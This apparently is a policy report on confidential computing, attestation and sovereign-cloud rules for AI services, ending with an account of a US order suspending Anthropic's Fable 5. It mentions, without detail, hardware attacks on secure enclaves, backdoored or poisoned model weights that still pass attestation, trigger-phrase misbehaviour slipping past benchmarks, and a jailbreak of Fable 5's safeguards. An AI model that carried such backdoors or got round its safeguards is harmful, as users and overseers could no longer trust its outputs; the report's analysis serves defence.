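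Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls TEEs critical to modern cloud computing. They are meant to protect a customer from the machine's owner, but the owner is the one party that can always open the case. A foreign cloud company also has the control over system software that the TEE.fail attack requires. When such a company says it cannot read its customers' data, the customers have to trust that it will not attach a device to its own server.

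Confidential computing is still useful because it stops a lone engineer from copying memory through the hypervisor, which is the method a bribed employee or a hacker with stolen passwords would use. A physical attack is harder, at least at the largest clouds. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by someone who works at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that these clouds have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. Several people would have to bring in equipment and install it, and any of them might talk. A small cloud company with a few racks in a shared building may have much weaker physical security, so its customers have more reason to worry.

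### The makers' replies

Intel answered that its memory encryption is not meant to stop attacks by someone with physical access, and cited a paper it had published in 2021. It did not plan to give WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and it kept to this position after TEE.fail. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. Both companies had stated this limit in their documents, but many customers bought the technology to protect themselves from the company that holds the machine, and for them the limit excludes much of the protection they wanted.

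Owners cannot patch existing processors against TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the part of the chip that encrypts memory. Intel recommends an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors for extra protection against attacks that redirect memory, such as Battering RAM, but has not offered it as a remedy for TEE.fail. Current AMD firmware checks for one kind of memory tampering at start-up and includes the result in the attestation report. Intel has published a specification called Platform Ownership Endorsement, under which a company signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. When the Ritual essay appeared, Intel had not released the software needed to use the specification, and AMD had announced nothing similar.

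Researchers have since found attacks that need no device. In April 2026 a team at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which let a dishonest cloud host read and change the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and forge their reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. This is worse in principle than the physical attacks, because the design is supposed to stop a dishonest host. The same month, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responded to research showing that a host could infer some data by watching how a protected machine uses shared parts of the processor. Intel said programmers could prevent this by following its guidance on how software inside the TEE should access memory. An operator would have to find out whether its AI software follows that guidance.

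### Trusting the chip maker instead of the cloud company

Even a TEE that resisted all these attacks would leave the operator dependent on the companies that hold the root keys. In their guide to AMD's design, Asad and colleagues write that a user must believe AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, has no exploitable flaw in its security firmware, and distributes genuine certificates. They conclude that the technology "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". If the server has an Nvidia accelerator, the operator must trust Nvidia as well.

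Whoever controls a chipmaker's root key could certify a signing key that belongs to no protected machine. An ordinary computer could then produce reports that every verifier would accept. To steal a patient's record, someone would also have to direct the authority's traffic to that computer, which the cloud provider could do. A European operator that rents Intel, AMD or Nvidia chips from an American cloud therefore relies on chipmakers and a cloud provider that the US government can give orders to.

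The Ritual essay makes this argument about secret American demands for records. It says Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root material for every processor they sell, but admits that this is speculation. No public evidence shows that a government has ordered a chip maker to forge an attestation. Such an order would involve at least two companies, and a leak could ruin the chip maker's business abroad. Without confidential computing, a government needs to order only the cloud provider. Dionna Glaze, who worked on the technology at Google until 2025, said its purpose was to make forced disclosure "technically too expensive", which seems a fair description of what it offers a foreign customer. Nvidia's signature provides very little assurance to a Chinese operator that already suspects Nvidia.

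This dependence creates another way to lose the service. The verifier needs certificates from Intel's online service to check Intel's reports, and it gets revocation information and reference values from Nvidia. If either company blocked an operator or revoked the certificates for its chips, the verifier would reject a healthy machine and the model would not restart. The provider can also switch off a protected virtual machine at any time, since none of these designs guarantees availability.

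### Ways to depend less on one company

An operator can run its own verifier or use a hosted service, such as Intel's Trust Authority or Microsoft's equivalent, which returns a signed result. According to Intel's setup guide, anyone may check a TDX report and decide which tests to apply. An operator that runs its own verifier does not have to trust a cloud company's statement about the company's own machines, and it can keep copies of certificates and reference values for use when a maker's service is down. Old copies will not show recent revocations, so the operator has to decide how many days it will accept them. The verifier still relies on the makers' root keys.

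The operator may also have little to compare the reports with. According to the Ritual essay, Intel's measurement on Microsoft's Azure covers a layer of Microsoft software that runs beneath the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published the source code, but customers cannot confirm that the running version was built from it, which is the problem Britain had with Huawei. Google signs the firmware for its protected machines but has not published the source. Its Intel reports also did not show whether a machine was in a Google building, though Google was reportedly working on this. Reports from Amazon's Nitro enclaves are simpler to check, but the enclaves rely on Amazon's own hypervisor and Amazon holds the root key, so they do not protect a customer from Amazon.

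Evidence from two makers sounds safer than evidence from one, but that depends on how the operator uses it. In an AI server the data passes through both the processor and the accelerator, and a failure in either exposes it. The same applies to an operator that runs copies of its model on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, since each copy holds the secret:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Here q is the chance that any one maker's protection fails and n is the number of makers, assuming that failures are independent. If q is 2 percent, the chance that at least one of two makers' protections fails is about 4 percent. Using two makers does help against altered answers, because the operator can compare the results. To keep the data secret, the operator would have to split it so that neither machine holds enough to reconstruct it. Cryptographers know how to compute on data split this way, but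 the machines must exchange so much data that the method is probably impractical for a large language model today.

Having a third party own the machine gives stronger protection. Suppose a local company that is not subject to foreign orders owns the building and the servers, while the foreign cloud company supplies the software. The cloud company could no longer use its hypervisor to read the protected memory, and its staff could not touch the hardware. The chip maker would have the root keys but no access to the machine or its network traffic. The local company could still attach a device to the servers, but the operator can visit its building, inspect its records and sue it in domestic courts.

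This works only if the operator knows that a report comes from one of those servers. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. The operator or its auditor can record each processor's identity when the server is installed, and the verifier can reject all others. A processor tampered with before installation would still get onto the list, so the operator also needs records of who handled the server earlier. For customers who cannot visit, the Proof of Cloud project sends people to confirm where particular processors are. The Ritual essay questions whether checking machines one at a time can scale, and the project's public register was not yet searchable.

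Open designs might eventually reduce dependence on chipmakers. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have developed an open-source root of trust called Caliptra, whose circuits anyone can study. But each maker still builds it into a closed chip and certifies the keys. The Trustless TEE Initiative plans more ambitious open hardware, whose keys would come from tiny physical variations in the silicon that probing would tend to destroy. Operators cannot yet plan purchases around this hardware, because the research on its signing chip alone is a four-year programme and buyers would still need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches the published design.

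The health authority's rule about patient records covers only a supplier's ordinary work, which does not include attaching devices to servers. A foreign cloud region with confidential computing can meet that rule, but only if the authority runs its own verifier and can account for all the measured software. The local company running foreign technology is the better choice, because confidential computing also protects it against a rigged hypervisor update, which was one of that option's main weaknesses. A defence ministry has to expect extraordinary measures, so it should keep its most sensitive prompts on machines in its own buildings.

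### Judging a claim of confidential AI

Suppliers use "confidential AI" for everything from encrypted disks to the full procedure described above. These questions help to tell them apart.

| Question | Useful answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts does the protection cover? | The processor, the accelerators and the connections between them | Only stored data and network traffic |
| Who checks the reports? | The customer can, with its own verifier | The supplier sends a pass or a fail |
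| What software is in the measurement? | Everything that handles readable prompts, with source code and repeatable builds | A hash of software that nobody outside can examine |
| Who can release the key? | Only the customer, after a fresh check at each start | The supplier keeps a spare copy |
| Who can touch the server? | A named company at a known site, with a list of processors | The supplier says only that physical attacks are out of scope |
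| What leaves the protected machine? | A list of logs, crash reports and telemetry, none containing prompts | No list |
| What happens when researchers find a flaw? | A deadline for updating, after which the verifier rejects old firmware | The verifier accepts any version |
| What if a chip maker's service stops? | Stored certificates and a rehearsed restart | Nobody has tried it |
| How much slower is it? | Figures for the customer's own model and typical requests | One average from a brochure |

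The operator can test some of the answers. It can change one harmless file in the approved image and confirm that the key service refuses to send the key. The service should also refuse if the operator resubmits yesterday's report or starts the machine with the accelerator's protection off. If the key arrives in any of these cases, the supplier's system is not properly checking the reports before it releases the key.

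None of these tests shows whether the model gives good answers. A measurement identifies software but doesn't show what it will do, so a program with a backdoor still has a valid hash, as do poisoned weights. The starting measurement may not cover the weights, because the machine often loads them later from a disk. In that case, the measured program has to check their hash before using them.

Chantasantitam and colleagues have built a system that can attest to more than this. It runs a task such as fine-tuning or a benchmark inside a protected machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, then signs a record of the inputs and outputs. A supplier could use it to prove that a model achieved a particular score, or was fine-tuned on a particular dataset, without handing over the model or the data. The overhead was under 11 percent for common tasks. However, the signatures depend on the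 same chip makers, and the researchers exclude physical attacks too.

A proven score also covers only the questions in the benchmark, so a model that misbehaves when its input contains a rare phrase could pass. The health authority would still need to run its own test records through the model, including records of patients with allergies that a summary must not leave out, and have a doctor read the results.

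## Judging sovereign-cloud offers and official ratings

Confidential computing can stop a cloud provider from reading a patient's record, but not from closing the customer's account. Companies sell "sovereign clouds" as an answer to both problems. The term covers any cloud service that its seller describes as at least partly protected from foreign control. The seller may mean only that the disks are in the customer's country, or may mean that the owner, staff and software are all domestic. Several governments now publish criteria to help buyers tell the difference.

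### Five kinds of offer

| What the offer changes | Example | What still depends on the foreign maker |
|---|---|---|
| Data location only | OpenAI's regional storage and processing in Europe and Asia | The model, the staff who run it, and the decision to keep serving the customer |
| Local staff and a local company | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Ownership, software and updates |
| Local operation of foreign software | S3NS in France, which runs Google's cloud technology | Updates, security patches and new features |
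| Fully disconnected installation | The air-gapped edition of Google Distributed Cloud | Licences, updates and replacement parts |
| Domestic stack | STACKIT, part of the German retail group Schwarz | Chips, their firmware and most other hardware |

OpenAI's regional service helps customers follow data-protection rules. But OpenAI is an American company, so the CLOUD Act can still reach the data.

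Meinhardt and colleagues consider the legal protection from AWS's European cloud narrower than that from the clouds local partners run with Google's and Microsoft's technology, because Amazon owns the AWS one. AWS plans to require its staff there to be EU citizens, not just EU residents. Local employees might refuse an order that broke European law, which would make it harder to cooperate with the order in secret. Amazon could still hide a change in the software it sends them.

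With S3NS, a French company holds the passwords and its engineers can test Google's updates before installing them. A disconnected installation goes further by removing the network link. Google also sells its Gemini models for disconnected installations, so a customer can use a leading American model without sending Google any prompts. Someone has to carry in, check and install each update, so the main buyers are defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure organisations. They should ask whether any licence expires and what the software does then.

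STACKIT develops its own cloud service, much of it from open-source software. Foreign companies help write that software, but they cannot withdraw the versions STACKIT already has.

The table's order is not a ranking. A ministry worried mainly about spying might prefer a disconnected Google installation on its own premises to STACKIT's shared data centres. A ministry planning for a ten-year break with the United States would do better with STACKIT, whose engineers could keep developing the software. Either ministry would probably pay more than it would for an ordinary cloud. Meinhardt and colleagues note that American providers' sovereign clouds are more expensive and more complicated to operate than their standard ones.

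### The Commission's rating system

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a rating system for comparing such offers in October 2025, alongside its call for bids to supply cloud services to EU institutions. The Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) clarified the following June that each bidder receives an overall score based on 48 criteria and a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) from 0 to 4. The accompanying guidance, the Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, defines the levels roughly as follows.

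| Level | Who controls the service | What the level means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Companies outside the EU, exclusively | Foreign law governs everything |
| SEAL-1 | Companies outside the EU, exclusively | EU law applies on paper but is hard to enforce |
| SEAL-2 | Companies outside the EU, indirectly | The customer controls its data and encryption; if the foreign maker withdraws, the service continues without updates or security patches |
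| SEAL-3 | Mostly EU companies, with marginal foreign control | Foreign law does not apply, and the provider guarantees that the service will continue |
| SEAL-4 | EU companies, completely | The service has no critical foreign dependency, including in its hardware |

The criteria fall under eight objectives. Supply chain counts for 20 percent of the overall score. Strategic control (mainly ownership and decision-making), operations, and technology count for 15 percent each. Legal exposure, data and AI, and security count for 10 percent each, and environmental sustainability counts for 5 percent.

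overall score = sum of (score on each objective × its weight)

Suppose a provider scores 80 percent on each of seven objectives but only 30 percent on supply chain, perhaps because it cannot say who writes its firmware. The seven objectives carry 80 percent of the weight, so the overall score is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30, or 70 percent, which looks respectable despite the weak supply chain.

Each answer earns a SEAL as well as points, but the overall SEAL is the lowest that the provider receives on any objective. If this provider earns SEAL-3 on seven objectives and SEAL-1 on supply chain, its overall level is SEAL-1. The buyer sets a minimum SEAL and uses the score only to compare bidders that reach it. If the minimum is SEAL-2, this provider is excluded despite its score of 70 percent, while a rival with SEAL-2 on every objective and a score of 60 percent stays in the competition.

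This is a sensible design, because high marks for recycling cannot make up for a foreign government's power to read the data. An operator should ignore a percentage in a brochure unless the SEAL comes with it, because legal exposure carries so little weight that a provider with no protection from foreign law could still score 90 percent. Public bodies can also change the points for each answer, so scores from two tenders may not be comparable.

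SEAL ratings rest more on documents than on inspection. Assessors use the bidder's answers and supporting papers, and add public information. The guidance refers to 43 questions and the clarification to 48 criteria, with no explanation of the difference. Nine of the questions concern only the companies involved. Assessors repeat 19 of the questions for every technical layer, which should help to expose a foreign component deep in the system. But the Commission acknowledges that checking bidders' statements about themselves took a lot of work, and it wants more standardised evidence next time. An operator can ask the provider for the answers behind its rating and test the ones that matter most.

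### Who won the Commission's contracts

In April 2026 the European Commission chose four winners, and required at least SEAL-2 from each.

| Winner | Technology | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Post Telecom of Luxembourg, with OVHcloud and CleverCloud of France | Their own | SEAL-3 |
| STACKIT of Germany | Its own | SEAL-3 |
| Scaleway of France | Its own | SEAL-3 |
| Proximus of Belgium, with S3NS, Clarence and Mistral | Based on Google's cloud technology | SEAL-2 |

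The contracts are worth up to €180 million over six years, according to The News' *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty*. That is at most €30 million a year on average across all four groups, too little to build a rival to Amazon. The award may matter more as an example. The Dutch government has since signed a framework agreement with STACKIT, and Denmark's state railway, Swiss federal bodies and Germany's public broadcasters have included sovereignty requirements in their purchases.

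The Proximus group is the disputed choice because its service would stop receiving Google's patches if Google withdrew or the US government ordered it to withdraw. The Commission replied that only EU companies operate the service, and that the result shows foreign technology can meet the minimum standard "within a strict and appropriate framework". The Commission also wanted several suppliers to avoid depending on one.

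Seven weeks later, the Commission gave its critics an argument when it wrote, in the preamble to its next proposal, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), that cloud providers' tailored "sovereign" versions do not solve the core problems of foreign law and possible disruption. The concern about foreign law applies more to AWS's version than to S3NS's, because the French company Thales controls S3NS. Disruption is a concern for both, because a cloud without patches would keep running but become easier to attack with every flaw that researchers published.

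Choosing S3NS as one of four suppliers seems reasonable for ordinary office work, because the Commission can move that work to one of the other three if Google's updates stop. The same choice would be riskier for a hospital with only one supplier.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The rating system is voluntary for buyers. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would require public bodies across the EU to buy cloud services that meet a set level. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* notes that the sudden suspension of a leading American AI model nine days after the proposal showed the kind of dependence that worried the Commission.

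Each member state would first list its public activities in areas such as health, energy, policing and defence, and assess the risks by considering how sensitive the data is, how much there is and what would happen if the service stopped. It would then assign each activity that affects public order to level 2, 3 or 4. All other public bodies would have to buy at level 1 or above. The Commission would issue guidance, but governments would make the assessments themselves, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

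The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out what each level requires. The last column gives the Commission's estimate of how much public-sector use belongs at each level, as reported in Digital Magazin's *Cloud*.

| Level | Who checks | Main requirements | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider itself | The company, its equipment and customers' data are in the EU; support can come from elsewhere under safeguards | 70% |
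| 2 | An independent auditor | Staff and support are in the EU; any foreign owner must be unable to read data or disrupt the service | 20% |
| 3 | An independent auditor | Staff are EU citizens; no foreign company or state controls the provider, unless the Commission has recognised its country | 9% |
| 4 | An independent auditor | No foreign control of the provider, without exceptions, and none over the development of its software | 1% |

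The estimates are rough. Digital Magazin describes them as shares of government data, while law firms have described them as shares of workloads or public services. These measures could differ a lot, since one tax database may hold more data than a thousand small websites. The estimates are also the Commission's expectations, and each government could decide otherwise.

At every level open to foreign-owned providers, the Act would require them to show that their home country does not make them report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reports since 2021, so Chinese-owned clouds would probably fail even at level 1.

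Level 2 is the hardest to interpret. A provider with an American owner would have to show that the US government could not obtain customers' data, interrupt the service or make the provider enforce American sanctions. Microsoft's French legal director told senators under oath that he could not guarantee the protection of data. Yet a senior EU official said that Amazon and Google would already qualify, according to Digital Magazin. Both statements can be true only if auditors accept measures that make foreign interference difficult but not impossible, even though the annex requires it to be "prevented".

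The choice of auditor therefore matters. The provider would choose and pay its own auditor. The auditor could not have done other related work for the provider in the previous year, and its fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would review the finding annually. The provider's national authority would then have 60 days to examine the evidence, and other member states another 60 to object. These safeguards are useful, but a provider could still look for the most lenient auditor and national authority.

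Foreign-owned companies could also reach level 3 if the Commission recognised their home country under Article 18. That country would need an EU decision approving its data protection, an open cloud market, and no powers to make a provider cut off service or withhold advanced technology. The United States appears to have both powers, given its sanctions and export controls, and so would not qualify. But Dennis-Kenji Kipker, who founded the Cyberintelligence Institute in Frankfurt, has drawn attention to this exception. According to Digital Magazin, the German news site netzpolitik.org adds that the Commission's data-protection decisions treat the US as a trustworthy partner despite serious concerns. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, expects American providers to find level 3 hard to reach.

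Local partnerships are a more likely route. S3NS might qualify for level 3 if its auditors found that Google did not control the company. Level 3 allows foreign software as long as auditors have examined the source code of components that matter for security, and the provider can block remote interference and has a plan for replacing the software. S3NS would not qualify for level 4, because Google decides how the software develops.

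### The Parliament's proposed changes

The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to the Act. On 11 November 2026 Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, who lead the Parliament's work on it, presented their draft changes. They said the Commission's text risked "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing", and they want accredited auditors to apply one European standard, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

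techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* describes the main changes. A common list would replace most national discretion over levels. Critical health information, social security and tax records would belong at level 3, and classified information, defence and intelligence at level 4. A government could depart from the list only by notifying the Commission and documenting its reasons.

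The list would partly answer a complaint from Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the Parliament, that the Commission's recommendation of level 2 for police, justice and border control would create "institutionalised dependence". It would also reduce the chance that a government under pressure from Washington quietly chooses a low level. But national circumstances differ, and a small country may not have a level 3 provider with spare capacity.

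Private companies in critical sectors such as energy, banking and health would have to make similar assessments. The rules would apply only to the critical activity, so a power company could keep its payroll on an ordinary cloud. Organisations using a non-compliant cloud would have six months to move. That seems too short for a large hospital, whose staff would have to transfer, test and secure dozens of connected systems.

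Some of the changes would help foreign providers. EU residents could do work that the Commission reserved for citizens, and the rules on keeping telemetry in the EU would be looser. The member states have removed defence and national security from their own draft, so the scope of level 4 is uncertain.

A committee vote is due in March 2027 and a vote of the full Parliament in April. The target for final adoption is late 2027, according to Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*.

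The health authority in the invented example should take the draft seriously when choosing a supplier. If the final version keeps the list, its patient records will probably need level 3. An American company's own cloud region would then qualify only if the Commission recognised the United States, however well confidential computing protected the records. A local company running foreign technology could still qualify.

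### What France and Germany require

The Commission's Act extends ideas that France had already tried in SecNumCloud, as Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* observes. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, uses SecNumCloud to qualify individual cloud services. The current version deals with foreign law mainly through ownership rules. The provider's head office must be in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24 percent of the company individually or 39 percent together. Any foreign supplier the provider uses must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data.

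These numbers are easier to check than the Act's general ban on foreign control, although a shareholder with 20 percent can still have influence through loans or an essential licence. France also has no equivalent to Article 18's exception for friendly countries.

SecNumCloud allows foreign software, and S3NS received the qualification in December 2025 for its service based on Google's technology. A qualified provider must be able to run the service day to day without relying on a foreign supplier, but it does not have to be able to develop the software alone. The qualification is therefore stronger evidence that data is protected from foreign access than that the service would avoid a slow decline if updates stopped.

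Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers both foreign law and disconnection in its criteria for cloud autonomy (C3A). An operator comparing a French qualification with a German assessment should examine the two separately. The operator can use company records and contracts to find out who has legal power over a provider, but needs a test to find out whether the service works when the provider's engineers cut the connection to the foreign maker.

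In a good disconnection test, engineers confirm that running machines stay on with the link cut, and they also start new machines, log in with staff accounts, restore a backup and replace an encryption certificate. An AI operator should also have them restart a model under confidential computing, which ordinarily relies on the chip makers' online services. The length of the test matters too, because a cloud that works alone for a weekend might stop after 30 days when a licence expires. Customers of AWS's European cloud should therefore ask how long its October 2026 test lasted and whether it included the AI services.

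### Are the labels misleading or too strict?

Meinhardt and colleagues report that critics have accused many offers sold as sovereign of "sovereignty washing", or renaming a dependence without reducing it. They found that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI give customers more control over some things, such as where data stays, but keep them dependent in the long term. Sellers have also benefited from the lack of an agreed meaning for the word "sovereignty". Participants in Gaia-X, a former attempt to build a common European cloud system, never agreed on what digital sovereignty meant, as its chief executive acknowledged in remarks quoted in Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*.

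The best reply is that published levels make such claims easier to check. A seller that claims SEAL-3 commits itself to specific answers, whereas it can call almost anything "sovereign". This reply is weakest at the Act's level 1, where providers assess themselves and would meet most requirements by running an ordinary data centre in the EU. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* notes that nothing in the Act expressly bars the large American clouds. Public bodies comparing bids could give European origin at most 15 of 120 points under the Commission's suggested limit, and disproportionate cost could justify staying with an American supplier.

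techUK, which represents technology companies in Britain, makes the contrary argument that the rules would shut out better services. It thinks that stricter levels and a six-month deadline would create far more demand than European providers could meet, and leave public bodies with worse technology. It puts the cost to the British economy at £19.55 billion to £22.34 billion over five years. That estimate assumes that British firms would lose all public contracts at levels 3 and 4, although the Commission could recognise Britain for level 3, which is what techUK is lobbying for.

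The Commission has not fully answered the worry about cost. Its internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the study behind the Act a negative opinion on second review. The board later let the proposal go ahead, but in *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* it asked officials to include the cost of moving systems in their summary of costs and benefits. For an old hospital system, moving could easily cost more than several years of cloud rental.

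The Commission cites its own tender as evidence of quality, saying all four winners met its technical standards and European providers were "closing the gap". This is fair evidence for general cloud services but weaker evidence for AI. Raconteur suggests the rules could push institutions towards certified providers that cannot support demanding AI work.

How much an operator would lose depends on what it wants to run. A European cloud with Nvidia accelerators can run an open-weight model about as well as an American cloud with the same chips, if it has enough of them. The European cloud cannot offer Claude or GPT unless their developers agree. The health authority needs short summaries of records, which a good open-weight model can write, so it would lose little quality at level 3. A research institute that needs the strongest available model for difficult mathematics would lose much more.

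Both criticisms are partly right, but they apply to different levels. Providers can most easily use levels 1 and 2 as marketing, while levels 3 and 4 are most likely to exclude useful services. If the Commission's estimates are correct, only about 10 percent of public-sector use would need levels 3 or 4, which would limit the damage from exclusion. But the law would then require little more than European data centres for most public services.

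### What a level proves about AI chips

None of these ratings shows that an AI chip is free of a hidden function. The Act's annex expressly excludes hardware from its criteria, even at level 4. Auditors would use asset registers, invoices and delivery notes to check that the equipment is in the EU. They could confirm that an Nvidia accelerator was in Frankfurt without learning anything about its circuits. Digital Magazin wrongly describes level 4 as full European control from hardware to software, and a buyer could easily make the same mistake.

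SEAL-4 does require a European supply chain down to the chips, so "level 4" could mean nearly opposite things under the two systems. No one can meet this requirement for AI. The EU makes less than 10 percent of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the US and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). Even SiPearl, a French company that designs server processors, has TSMC manufacture them in Taiwan.

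After its tender, the Commission concluded that SEAL-4, the top level, was not relevant for now. It suggested relaxing the level so that buyers could better distinguish between providers, for example by how well each could resist a hostile takeover. That would make SEAL-4 more useful, but if the Commission still applied the name "full digital sovereignty" to services on American chips, it would be overstating their sovereignty, as it criticises sellers for doing.

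It is also easy to read too much into a SEAL-3 rating. The Commission described services at this level as "immune from supply chain disruption from non-EU third parties". But its detailed supply-chain requirements for SEAL-3 concern where companies design and run services, and only those for SEAL-4 mention the origin of components. Scaleway and OVHcloud both rent out Nvidia accelerators. An American export ban would stop them from buying more, though they could keep using the ones they have. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access shows that Washington can attach conditions even to chips already installed abroad.

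A buyer can reduce this gap a little. The framework lets each public body decide which services are critical and must reach the minimum SEAL. The Commission's basic list covers computing, storage, networks, security and identity. An operator buying AI services should add accelerators, their drivers and their firmware to that list. It should then ask the provider how many spare accelerators it has and how long it could meet demand without new deliveries.

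The Act exempts the chip itself, but firmware and drivers are computer code, so they seem to count as software. If they do, auditors at level 3 would need to examine security-related source code that Nvidia largely keeps closed. At level 4, no foreign company could control the code's development, which would rule out every service that runs on Nvidia accelerators. Auditors could avoid this by treating the code as part of the hardware, but then the level would provide no evidence about updates, which are the easiest way for a maker to interfere. The Parliament and the member states should settle how to classify this code before any ministry plans a level 4 AI system.

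Local control gives some protection against the chip maker, even though it proves nothing about the chip. A domestic cloud company decides when to install Nvidia's firmware and can test it on spare machines first. It can also block the servers' outgoing connections, and Nvidia has no account it could use to unblock them. An operator should therefore ask whether a domestic provider takes these precautions, since a provider could reach SEAL-3 and still install every update the day it arrives.

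## Writing the contract and preparing to lose the supplier

A domestic cloud company can postpone Nvidia's updates, but it cannot keep a hosted American model running after the developer switches it off. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew both three days later after an order from the US government. The two products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

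### The suspension of Fable 5

The US Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June (10:21 pm in London and 11:21 pm in Berlin). The order took effect immediately and covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to Fable 5 for all its customers, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

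On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for about 18 days.

The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that such letters don't need approval from the other departments that review licences. The department could therefore act alone within days of the models' release.

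The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's case as presented by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

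Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. It later found that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. It also objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. The letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. If Anthropic's comparison is sound, the order denied allied users a capability they could still get from a Chinese model.

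The legal basis was also doubtful. Users of a hosted model never receive its weights or code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating each answer as an export is "a considerable stretch". The department had cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, but applied it to all foreign nationals. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

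In return, Anthropic agreed to help develop standards for future models and to report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It also added a filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also stops harmless programming requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8, so customers got back a slightly different service from the one they had lost.

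The government also slowed OpenAI's next release. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that on 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers the government had cleared. The Stack cited a count of 20 partners. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It released the model more widely on 9 July, after further government testing. A White House official told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that no permission "is required or granted", but Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. For several days in late June, most customers could not use the newest model from either company. Anyone who had planned to replace one with the other would have had to use older versions.

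British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Few of them can have built anything essential on a model that had been available for three days, but an order covering all of Anthropic's models would have done much more damage. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national defence. *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (Foo and Bayer, 2026) reports that European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said such measures should not discriminate against partners, and that officials were studying the practical consequences for European users.

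European companies mostly kept their American suppliers. Siemens, Renault and Orange said they use models from Europe, the US and China, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Using several suppliers reduces the risk from losing one only if another supplier's model can take over the work. A company that uses Claude only to write code and DeepSeek only to translate brochures has no fallback for either task.

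### Interruptions in The Hague, India and the Gulf

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries war crimes. Americans who provide services to a sanctioned person risk fines and up to 20 years in prison. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped serving the court, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

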